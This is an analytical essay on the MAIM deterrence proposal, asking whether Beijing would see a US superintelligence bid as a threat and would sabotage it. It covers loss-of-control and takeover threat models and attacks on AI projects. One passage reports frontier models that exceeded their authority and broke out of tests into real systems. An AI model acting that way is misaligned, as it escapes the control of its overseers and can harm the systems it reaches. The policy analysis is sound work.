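# Chinese Incentives in the MAIM Proposal of "Superintelligence Strategy"

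## The MAIM proposal and what it says about China

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing in artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a policy paper released in March of that year in a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

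"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. For nonproliferation, it calls for governments to keep AI chips, trained models and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they already try to do with fissile material. For competitiveness, it calls for the United States to strengthen its economy and armed forces through AI and to depend less on Taiwan for chips.

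*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" in which the US would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. In a March 2025 podcast interview, Hendrycks objected that competition with China had become so close that nobody could count on a substantial lead (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). Hendrycks and Schmidt's summary for the general public, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* in Time, opens with the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that had startled American observers two months earlier.

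### The argument for deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks roughly estimated that a company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 world-class ones, all of them AI copies working around the clock at 100 times human speed. If that happened, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. This matters because the US and China are, on most accounts, only months apart, and a gap that small would not normally alarm anyone.

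A rival that starts a recursion could endanger other states whether or not it keeps control of the resulting AI. If it keeps control, it may hold a strategic monopoly, the ability to impose its will on all other states, including those with nuclear weapons. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find submarines and a breakthrough in missile defence. Either could leave other nuclear powers unable to strike back after an attack. If the rival loses control, everybody is in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks pointed out that the three most cited AI researchers (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever) all regard loss of control as a real possibility.

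This dilemma is attractive because a threatened state does not have to work out which outcome is more likely. A government has a reason to stop American engineers whether it thinks they are competent or reckless. Both halves of the dilemma assume that the project will reach superintelligence, so a government that doubts this can ignore them.

Third, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that big AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gave the fullest account of this argument six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics. According to the reply, frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the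 best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that a developer in a race cannot spare.

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", and they rank the options on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical ("kinetic") attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that reach beyond AI. They do not expect states to need the upper rungs, and Hendrycks told Frazier that kinetic strikes would be "pretty needless". A state that climbs one rung also signals that it objects and might climb another, which gives the other side a chance to stop.

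"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes from these steps that a state seeking a monopoly should expect rivals to disable its project, and that this expectation may deter it from trying.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under MAD, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return, so neither side gains by striking first. The threat of retaliation has failed if either side has to carry it out.

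Unlike a retaliatory strike under MAD, a maiming attack is meant to stop the danger before it exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and they use the difference from MAD to dismiss several objections. Critics had asked, for example, how MAIM could deter anyone if the victim of sabotage could not tell who had done it. They reply that the threat does not depend on retaliation, so the victim does not need to identify the attacker, and that expecting sabotage from somebody is enough to deter a developer. They also set a lower bar for success. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, while MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

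This answers the objection about attribution, but it creates a problem that MAD does not have. A government that has lost a city knows it has been attacked, whereas a government considering a maiming attack has to act on a forecast that another country's data centres will produce something unprecedented and intolerable within months or a few years. It then has to strike a nuclear power first, in peacetime. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily disagree about whether the time to attack had come. MAIM therefore depends on what the threatened state's leaders believe about AI more than MAD ever depended on anyone's beliefs about physics.

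### A prediction and a piece of advice

Some of the confusion about MAIM arises because *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the name for both a prediction and a piece of advice. It predicts that states will threaten or sabotage each other's superintelligence projects whether or not anyone recommends it. It advises states, since this will happen anyway, to make it predictable and keep bloodshed low. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a critic of MAIM and a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls these "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM and notes that the original paper defends both.

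Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre's power supply does not black out a city. They also want rivals to be able to see into each other's projects and eventually inspect them. Hendrycks and Khoja add talks about red lines, the thresholds that a state says will trigger a response, and name an intelligence recursion as the obvious candidate. They advise against hardening AI projects heavily against attack, since a rival could take that as preparation for a breakout. Without such measures, they say, there will be a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack early and on poor information.

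The prediction is harder to pin down because the sources differ on whether MAIM already exists. "Superintelligence Strategy" says in its abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in the questions and answers at the end it says that MAIM "may soon exist". In the Time essay, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect that it "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China currently talked in these terms. He did not think the idea was on China's radar.

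These statements are compatible if the present-tense version means only that each side's data centres are vulnerable now. The intention to exploit this would come later, when leaders grasp what is at stake. But then MAIM is not yet a deterrence regime in the ordinary sense, since deterrence needs somebody who is prepared to act. Red lines and remote data centres would reduce an existing danger if Beijing is already inclined to sabotage, but otherwise somebody would first have to persuade it to be alarmed. Delaney openly includes raising China's awareness of the risks of racing among his policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, which would hardly be necessary if MAIM were already the default.

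### China in the paper

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses China in four contexts that bear on the argument. The most important is its rejection of a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence, where it says China "would not sit idle" while the US ran such a programme. The American side of MAIM depends on this prediction, which the paper presents as an inference about what any great power would do in China's position.

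"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that the US could not plausibly keep such a project secret from China. In the interview, Hendrycks said that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished, and that the US is "basically an open book" in AI anyway. He did not want American companies to try to change this, because security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years and would mean losing the many Chinese nationals in the laboratories. He said it would also make the situation less stable, because a rival who cannot see what is going on has more reason to assume the worst. These points support the idea that Beijing could find out about an American bid in time, but they don't show that it would interpret the evidence as Hendrycks does.

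Elsewhere, "Superintelligence Strategy" treats China as a possible partner. Its nonproliferation section suggests that the US could urge China to safeguard its AI chips out of self-interest, since terrorists with access to advanced AI would threaten both countries. This requires only that Beijing want to keep hackers and bioweapons makers from becoming better equipped, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

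Finally, "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that China could gain a decisive lead by seizing Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. This reverses the roles, making China the potential front-runner and the country that would have to fear a maiming attack. Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States and China were roughly level in models and data, that China could build power plants faster, and that chips were the main American advantage. He estimated that China was spending about $50 billion a year on its own chip industry, and cited forecasters who put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20 percent or more.

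The argument is meant to apply in both directions. In the Time essay, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask readers to imagine that Beijing is on the verge of a recursion, and say that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expect Xi Jinping, or Vladimir Putin, to respond "in a similar fashion" if the US gets there first. This makes the point well to an American audience, but the only evidence it offers for how Xi would respond is the reader's own sense of what Washington would do. The essay also recommends MAIM as a way for the US to keep its strategic advantage and restrain its rivals, which makes MAIM sound much less mutual than its name suggests.

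The case rests on a general theory that states put their survival first, cannot trust a rival's promises about how it would use overwhelming power, and will act to prevent a monopoly if they can. Nothing in this theory is specific to China. Delaney observes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may be a likelier saboteur because it has little hope of competing. None of the 52 entries in the paper's bibliography is a Chinese policy document or a study of Chinese AI policy. The nearest are a Reuters item on China's state chip fund, a report by a US commission, a work by the political scientist Graham Allison, and a history by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson of American plans in the 1960s to stop China's nuclear programme. When critics doubted that governments would have the foresight to act, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that "we should assume" Chinese analysts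 are as alert to these points as American ones.

This approach has a decent defence. If the theory is right, current Chinese policy papers are irrelevant, because the pressures will be the same whatever officials now write, and opinion will follow once AI is powerful enough. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have sounded absurd to people in 1930. But while this kind of theory can be used to predict what states will do once they see the danger, it is a much weaker guide to whether they will see it, how soon, and what else they might do about it. A state that fears falling behind can sabotage the leader, but it can also copy the leader, steal from it, bargain with it or build faster. The argument therefore also needs information about the particular state.

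For Beijing, the argument depends on three questions. They differ slightly from Delaney's three premises for the case, which deal only with a Chinese response to an American project.

1. Would Beijing see a US superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, and see it early enough to act?
2. If it did, would it choose sabotage over the alternatives, at the risk of war with the US, and would the sabotage stop the project?
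3. Would the threat of American sabotage lead Beijing to hold back a superintelligence project of its own?

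## Whether Beijing would see a US superintelligence project as a threat to its survival

MAIM requires Beijing to see a US superintelligence project as a threat to China's survival. For that, Beijing would have to believe that superintelligence is possible soon, and that the US would either turn a small lead into a strategic monopoly and use it against China or lose control of the superintelligence. A leader who believes only that superintelligence is coming has a reason to compete, but not yet to fear for the country's survival.

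Delaney sets quite a high threshold for such a threat, requiring China to expect either that the Communist Party would fall from power or that the country would cease to be a great power. He adds that the US could not win everything just by reaching some level of AI a week before China. The size of the gap matters, and if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, Beijing has little reason to expect this kind of defeat.

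In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that MAIM was probably not on China's radar. He expected AI to become "more salient" that year, perhaps after a big advance in AI agents. He also expected a growing number of important decision-makers to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school" in believing that AI is very powerful, and that human-level AI and a huge wave of automation may arrive this decade. "Whenever that happens," Hendrycks said, states would conclude that they could not let each other start an intelligence explosion.

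The claim about Beijing is therefore a forecast that Chinese leaders will treat an American bid for superintelligence as intolerable if they come to think about AI as people in San Francisco do. They would have to reach that view before the recursion finishes, or it would be too late. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Delaney thinks months to years would probably give China time to notice, though a sudden breakthrough could still catch it by surprise.

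### Reasons Beijing might not be alarmed

Delaney's first objection is that a larger share of influential people in China than in the US seem to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever scale up to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American superintelligence may take China by surprise while it is working on other designs that need less computing power. That would be a bad outcome for MAIM, because nobody would have acted on a real danger.

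China would face this problem even with good spying. Hendrycks told Frazier that one undisclosed flaw in the messaging service Slack would let China see nearly everything going on inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Chinese analysts would still have to decide whether to believe what American engineers expect of their own work. As Delaney puts it, predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking current work through espionage.

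Delaney doubts that even a superintelligence could easily disarm a nuclear power before that power noticed and acted. Governments can keep their command systems off all outside networks, which rules out most cyberattacks. He thinks more exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the particular weapon matters less than the pace of development, because a state with sole access to superintelligence could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

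American experts disagree about whether a rival's superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the question with the journalist Derek Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026). Sheehan recalled US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that a Chinese superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave it permanently subservient. But people who work on nuclear security, Sheehan said, "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". If the nuclear specialists are right, a Chinese planner could regard American superintelligence as a serious setback that China would survive. China, however, has far fewer warheads than the US or Russia, so its planners may be less sure than their American counterparts that their country would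 survive.

Delaney nevertheless thinks Beijing will more likely than not come to expect disempowerment, mainly because he expects its awareness to grow as AI improves. He worries, though, that the Chinese establishment may find futuristic talk of a monopoly hard to take seriously.

### Whether Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Delaney, his colleague Peter Wildeford, and Abecassis by asking readers to assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. They gave two reasons. The first was that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, because that is their job. The second was that many American security analysts already know the argument about superintelligence.

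The assumption is sensible for planners, since underestimating an opponent is usually the worse mistake, but it is weak evidence about Beijing because people can be aware of an argument and still reject it. In 2025, the year of the MAIM paper, Su Ruolin (苏若林) and Jia Kai (贾开), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), a critique of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that the comparison hides differences in what the two technologies are and how they affect security. They also object to viewing US–China competition through the Cold War, which they say oversimplifies the world and leaves out everyone else. They have plainly thought about the strategic importance of AI, yet they reject the nuclear and Cold War comparisons that make MAIM look natural.

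Analysts also have to persuade China's leaders, who may see AI differently. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every new development as a sign of how close human-level AI is, whereas China's political leaders don't have that endpoint in mind. According to Sheehan, Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge range of industries, and the government's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", is about applying it to manufacturing, research and other fields. AI is still the technology Chinese leaders care about most by a wide margin. But if they heard that an American laboratory had automated its research, they might first think of it as news about productivity.

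### What Chinese officials have published

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, would be the official in Beijing most likely to hold the beliefs that Hendrycks and Khoja assume, since his ministry handles foreign espionage. On 13 September 2026, Chen published an essay on six risks from AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. The Chinese financial news site JRJ (金融界) described the six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

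Chen puts political security first. He warns that "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, machine-written posts and automated commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. He puts cyberattacks second, and names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which some states and organisations can find software flaws in bulk, link them into attacks automatically and endanger China's critical infrastructure. His other concerns are espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and the changing character of war.

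Some of this sounds close to MAIM. Chen fears for the Party's hold on power, which is half of Delaney's test, but the danger he describes is propaganda made with existing tools. He also writes of monopoly, but in a much more ordinary sense than Hendrycks does. He means that certain countries use trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models to stop others from catching up. On war, he writes that whoever gets finer perception, better judgement and more precise strikes from algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. That is a large advantage, but much less than the power to cancel another country's nuclear deterrent.

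Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), pointed out that Chen did not mention human extinction. His essay appeared just after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, which China had rebuffed as "fearmongering". According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He also urged readers to seize the opportunities AI offers.

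Chen's silence on superintelligence is only weak evidence of what he privately believes. He was writing a magazine essay, not an intelligence assessment, and a ministry planning for an American monopoly might well avoid mentioning it in public. His silence matters more for deterrence, since a fear that Beijing does not express will not make Washington more cautious.

Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger statement in Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

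*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post about the Chinese debate, reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. Its key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can mean "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI that designs its own successors.

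The Chinese text somewhat supports the stronger translation. Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can improve itself through repeated cycles, and says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, with limits that existing methods struggle to predict. "Explosion" therefore probably means more than a rapid series of product launches. The editors also seem to have stood by the warning, since the journal's website repeated it word for word in a shorter version published on 27 November, Qiushi's (求是网) *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

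Still, it is one sentence in a long essay, and the essay's proposals are less urgent than that sentence implies. Qing Yuan wants countries to share safety tools, keep AI under human control and build trust by working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected a rival to start a fatal intelligence explosion within a year or two would propose faster measures.

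Other official writing is more measured. In October 2026, Hu Naying of the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's (新华每日电讯) *AI越界警示* (2026) about recent cases in which frontier models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Hu wrote that the cases show a gap has opened between what models can do and what restrains them, but do not show that AI is generally out of control. In the academy's own tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Chinese institutions are thus gathering first-hand evidence about loss of control, which Hendrycks would expect to start shifting opinion.

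### Human-level AI without superintelligence

Chinese companies may take human-level AI more seriously than Chinese officials do. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that he was an outlier in thinking that Chinese firms take human-level AI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, both give human-level AI as their goal. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to that goal. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, co-founder of the developer Z.ai, has called self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI.

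However, jacquesthibs, who wrote the blog post on *Qiushi*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, but other sources fit it. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI arriving slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than through a sudden explosion inside a data centre. Qian suspects that each country's vision reflects what it already has, since China has a deep robotics industry but too few advanced chips, while the US has plenty of chips but is weaker in robotics. In August 2026, an opinion piece in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai Global, *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, warned that the leap from human-level AI to superintelligence "still faces numerous obstacles".

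This distinction is a problem for Hendrycks's forecast. He predicted that leaders would join the San Francisco school, whose central belief is that human-level AI may be near, and he treated fear of an intelligence explosion as the natural next step. Chinese firms seem to share the belief but not to fear an explosion. If human-level AI arrives gradually and then levels off, a country a few months behind will only get it a few months later. But a company trying to make AI improve itself is already working on the mechanism that Hendrycks thinks leads to superintelligence, and its managers could change their minds quickly if the method worked better than they expected.

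Commentators outside the companies also give reasons for calm. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, described AI as first of all a tool and wrote that the gap between the US and China at the frontier keeps narrowing, citing recent models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A reader persuaded by this will doubt that the US can build a decisive lead. The scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, according to his translator's introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*. His forecast may lead readers to doubt that the US can afford to keep pursuing such a lead.

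Superintelligence is publicly discussed in China, though. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to it (Peng and Zeng [彭飞 and 曾毅], 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, said that people are enthusiastic about human-level AI but have many misgivings about superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, replied that human-level AI is an information-processing tool, whereas people regard superintelligence as something close to a living being, which humans would struggle to understand or control. Zeng thought no earlier technology was a good guide to it, and the dialogue gives failed alignment and loss of control as the core risk. It offered ordinary newspaper readers much of the *Qiushi* essay's warning ten months before that essay appeared.

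### Loss of control and American dominance

Under MAIM, fear of losing control of AI and fear of American dominance lead to the same response, but Chinese writers tend to treat them as separate concerns. In Qing Yuan's essay, the threat to human survival is AI that escapes control, and Qing Yuan stresses that such risks cross borders and are too much for any single country to handle. The United States appears later, as one of the "certain countries" that Qing Yuan says treat AI as a security weapon, impose repeated export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The harm Qing Yuan attributes to these actions is a wider gap between rich and poor countries and a loss of trust between great powers.

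The same holds for writers whose main subject is American power. Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (梅阳, 2026) argued in October 2026 that the US was turning AI into a national project of strategic competition. Mei was responding to President Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. Beijing's response was mild. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The renaming also makes Chinese fears of superintelligence harder to identify, because a Chinese article about American "superintelligence" may now be about ordinary AI.

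A government that mainly fears loss of control over AI has little reason to care which country's laboratory makes the fatal mistake, so it should worry about its own companies too. It also has an interest in shared testing, incident reports and agreed limits, such as the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi in November 2026. It might still consider sabotage as a last resort, but that would wreck the cooperation it needs.

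A government that mainly fears American dominance wants more chips, better models and an end to export controls. It may suspect that a joint slowdown would keep it in second place. Sabotage makes more sense for such a government than a slowdown does, but only if it thinks American dominance would be total and permanent, and neither Chen nor Qing Yuan makes that claim. A government that thinks it can still catch up has less dangerous options than attacking data centres in the United States.

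## Whether Beijing would sabotage a US project, and whether that would stop it

Suppose Beijing does come to believe that an American project will end in a strategic monopoly. It still has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk. As an illustration, sabotage pays if

(chance the US project brings a monopoly) × (chance sabotage prevents it) × (loss avoided) > expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose Beijing thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of producing an American monopoly, that sabotage would have a 50 percent chance of preventing it, and that the monopoly would do China 100 units of harm. The expected benefit of sabotage is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If Beijing thinks war with the United States would be as bad as the monopoly, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance of it leading to war is below 15 percent.

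These numbers are invented, but the condition helps show which part of Beijing's decision each objection to MAIM affects. However, it compares sabotage only with doing nothing, and Beijing has other options.

### Following fast instead of attacking

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes the main alternative to sabotage in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach human-level AI first, because they expect China to be better at using it. They would then want to spy on American laboratories, and might see attacking them as counterproductive. Mueller adds that they might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AI that a private company had built.

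Spying could go as far as stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could do this if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that theft is "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it narrows the gap between the two countries. This stretches the term a long way, because theft leaves the American project running. Theft would give both countries superintelligence, whereas MAIM is supposed to keep either from rushing to it.

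The appeal of following depends on how far behind China is, and estimates vary. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that American policymakers had relied on might be gone.

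Kimi K3 did worse on other tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was well behind at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder also reports a British government estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Neither figure compares countries directly, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

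In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A reasonable summary is that China trails by four to nine months, and a government that close to the leader has little reason to start a war over AI.

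But China may be following US progress by a method that Washington can partly block. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies with doing more with less computing power. Training on another model in this way, called distillation, requires access to that model's answers. A company in the middle of an intelligence recursion could keep its best models to itself, leaving Chinese developers nothing to copy unless they stole it.

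Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a small gap today may not stay small. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". At a decade per year, a country six months behind would be missing research that now takes five years, and at a decade per month, research that now takes sixty. Delaney adds that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

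Fast following is therefore a good reason for Beijing not to attack now. In the illustration, if fast following halves the chance of a monopoly to 15 percent, it also halves the risk of war that Beijing should accept, to 7.5 percent. But Beijing might not discover that following no longer works until a recursion has begun, when it would have the least time to do anything else.

### The risk of retaliation

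Delaney thinks China would fear that an attack, especially a physical one on American soil, might start a major direct war, which no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought. AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that Washington could mistake an attack on it for a broader one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They write that China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

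In an early critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, which can itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as security officials understand what superintelligence could do.

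This might help Beijing justify an attack to other governments. It would reduce the risk of retaliation only if Washington accepted the justification. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most American AI companies are planning for a recursion, so an American president would have to accept that ordinary corporate research plans had amounted to an act of war.

Delaney describes physical strikes on civilian AI projects as far outside accepted behaviour, but that norm is already changing somewhat. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though Iran was already in a conflict with the US and neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons.

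Delaney's version of the escalation ladder includes assassinating researchers and goes up to nuclear detonations. Beijing could limit the risk by staying near the bottom, for example by hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost so little that even a very small chance of success could justify them. Beijing might well try these low-cost attacks, but they are also the least likely to stop a project.

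### How much sabotage would achieve

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, doubts that any of the usual methods of sabotage would do more than slow a project down. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good version. Software that destroys hardware also has limits. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in make and belong to different operators, who could cut the power before such an attack spread far.

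Abecassis has also watched war games in which the US and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries usually continued development, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen even physical strikes halt it in a game. He admits the sample is limited.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he, Rehman and Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney is more optimistic about sabotage, because computing power is still concentrated in a few places. He suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US unable to trust its own models for military work. He also thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could burn out enough electronics to set AI back by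 years, but Washington would hardly treat that as a limited attack.

Sabotage that is more likely to work therefore also tends to bring more damaging retaliation, so Beijing probably has no way to stop the project that would bring only mild retaliation. The illustration doesn't show this link because it gives the chance of success and the damage from retaliation fixed values.

A delay might still be enough. If China trails by about six months, setting the US back six months could bring the two countries roughly level. But Washington would see an attack that Beijing used to catch up as a move in the race, and Delaney expects that the US would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead at home. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

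### Choosing the moment

Beijing would also have to decide when to attack. Delaney warns that the US could add computing power and expand its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Abecassis sees the same problem with making an intelligence recursion the red line, since AI already helps AI researchers and will speed up their work smoothly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence does not need precise lines anyway. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence,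 roughly human-level AI) would be too vague, but they think governments could refine their lines through continuing talks or, failing that, by using early sabotage as a signal.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that a vague threat can restrain the country that receives it. However, its power grid example is awkward for MAIM, because there the United States makes the vague threat to deter cyberattacks on its infrastructure, and Beijing's sabotage of a US project would be a very similar attack. A government that keeps its red line vague also usually has some idea of where the line is. Beijing may not, since nobody knows at what point automated research becomes dangerous, and keeping the line vague would not help it decide when to attack.

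Better intelligence would help, but Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), sees four obstacles:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, needed much less infrastructure than American models.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival has understood them.
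- Work on frontier models is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the US.
- Watching a rival's research looks much like stealing it, so the watching can itself raise tensions.

Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because security at American laboratories is so poor. Even so, Beijing could mistake a harmless expansion of data centres for a bid for superintelligence and attack needlessly, or it could miss a real bid. Each side might also strike first because it believed the other was about to. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also feared premature attacks, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

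Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's inspections and talks would reduce the danger. This is a fair defence of MAIM as advice, but it does not support MAIM as a prediction, because Beijing would be just as uncertain whatever the cause. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a government needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

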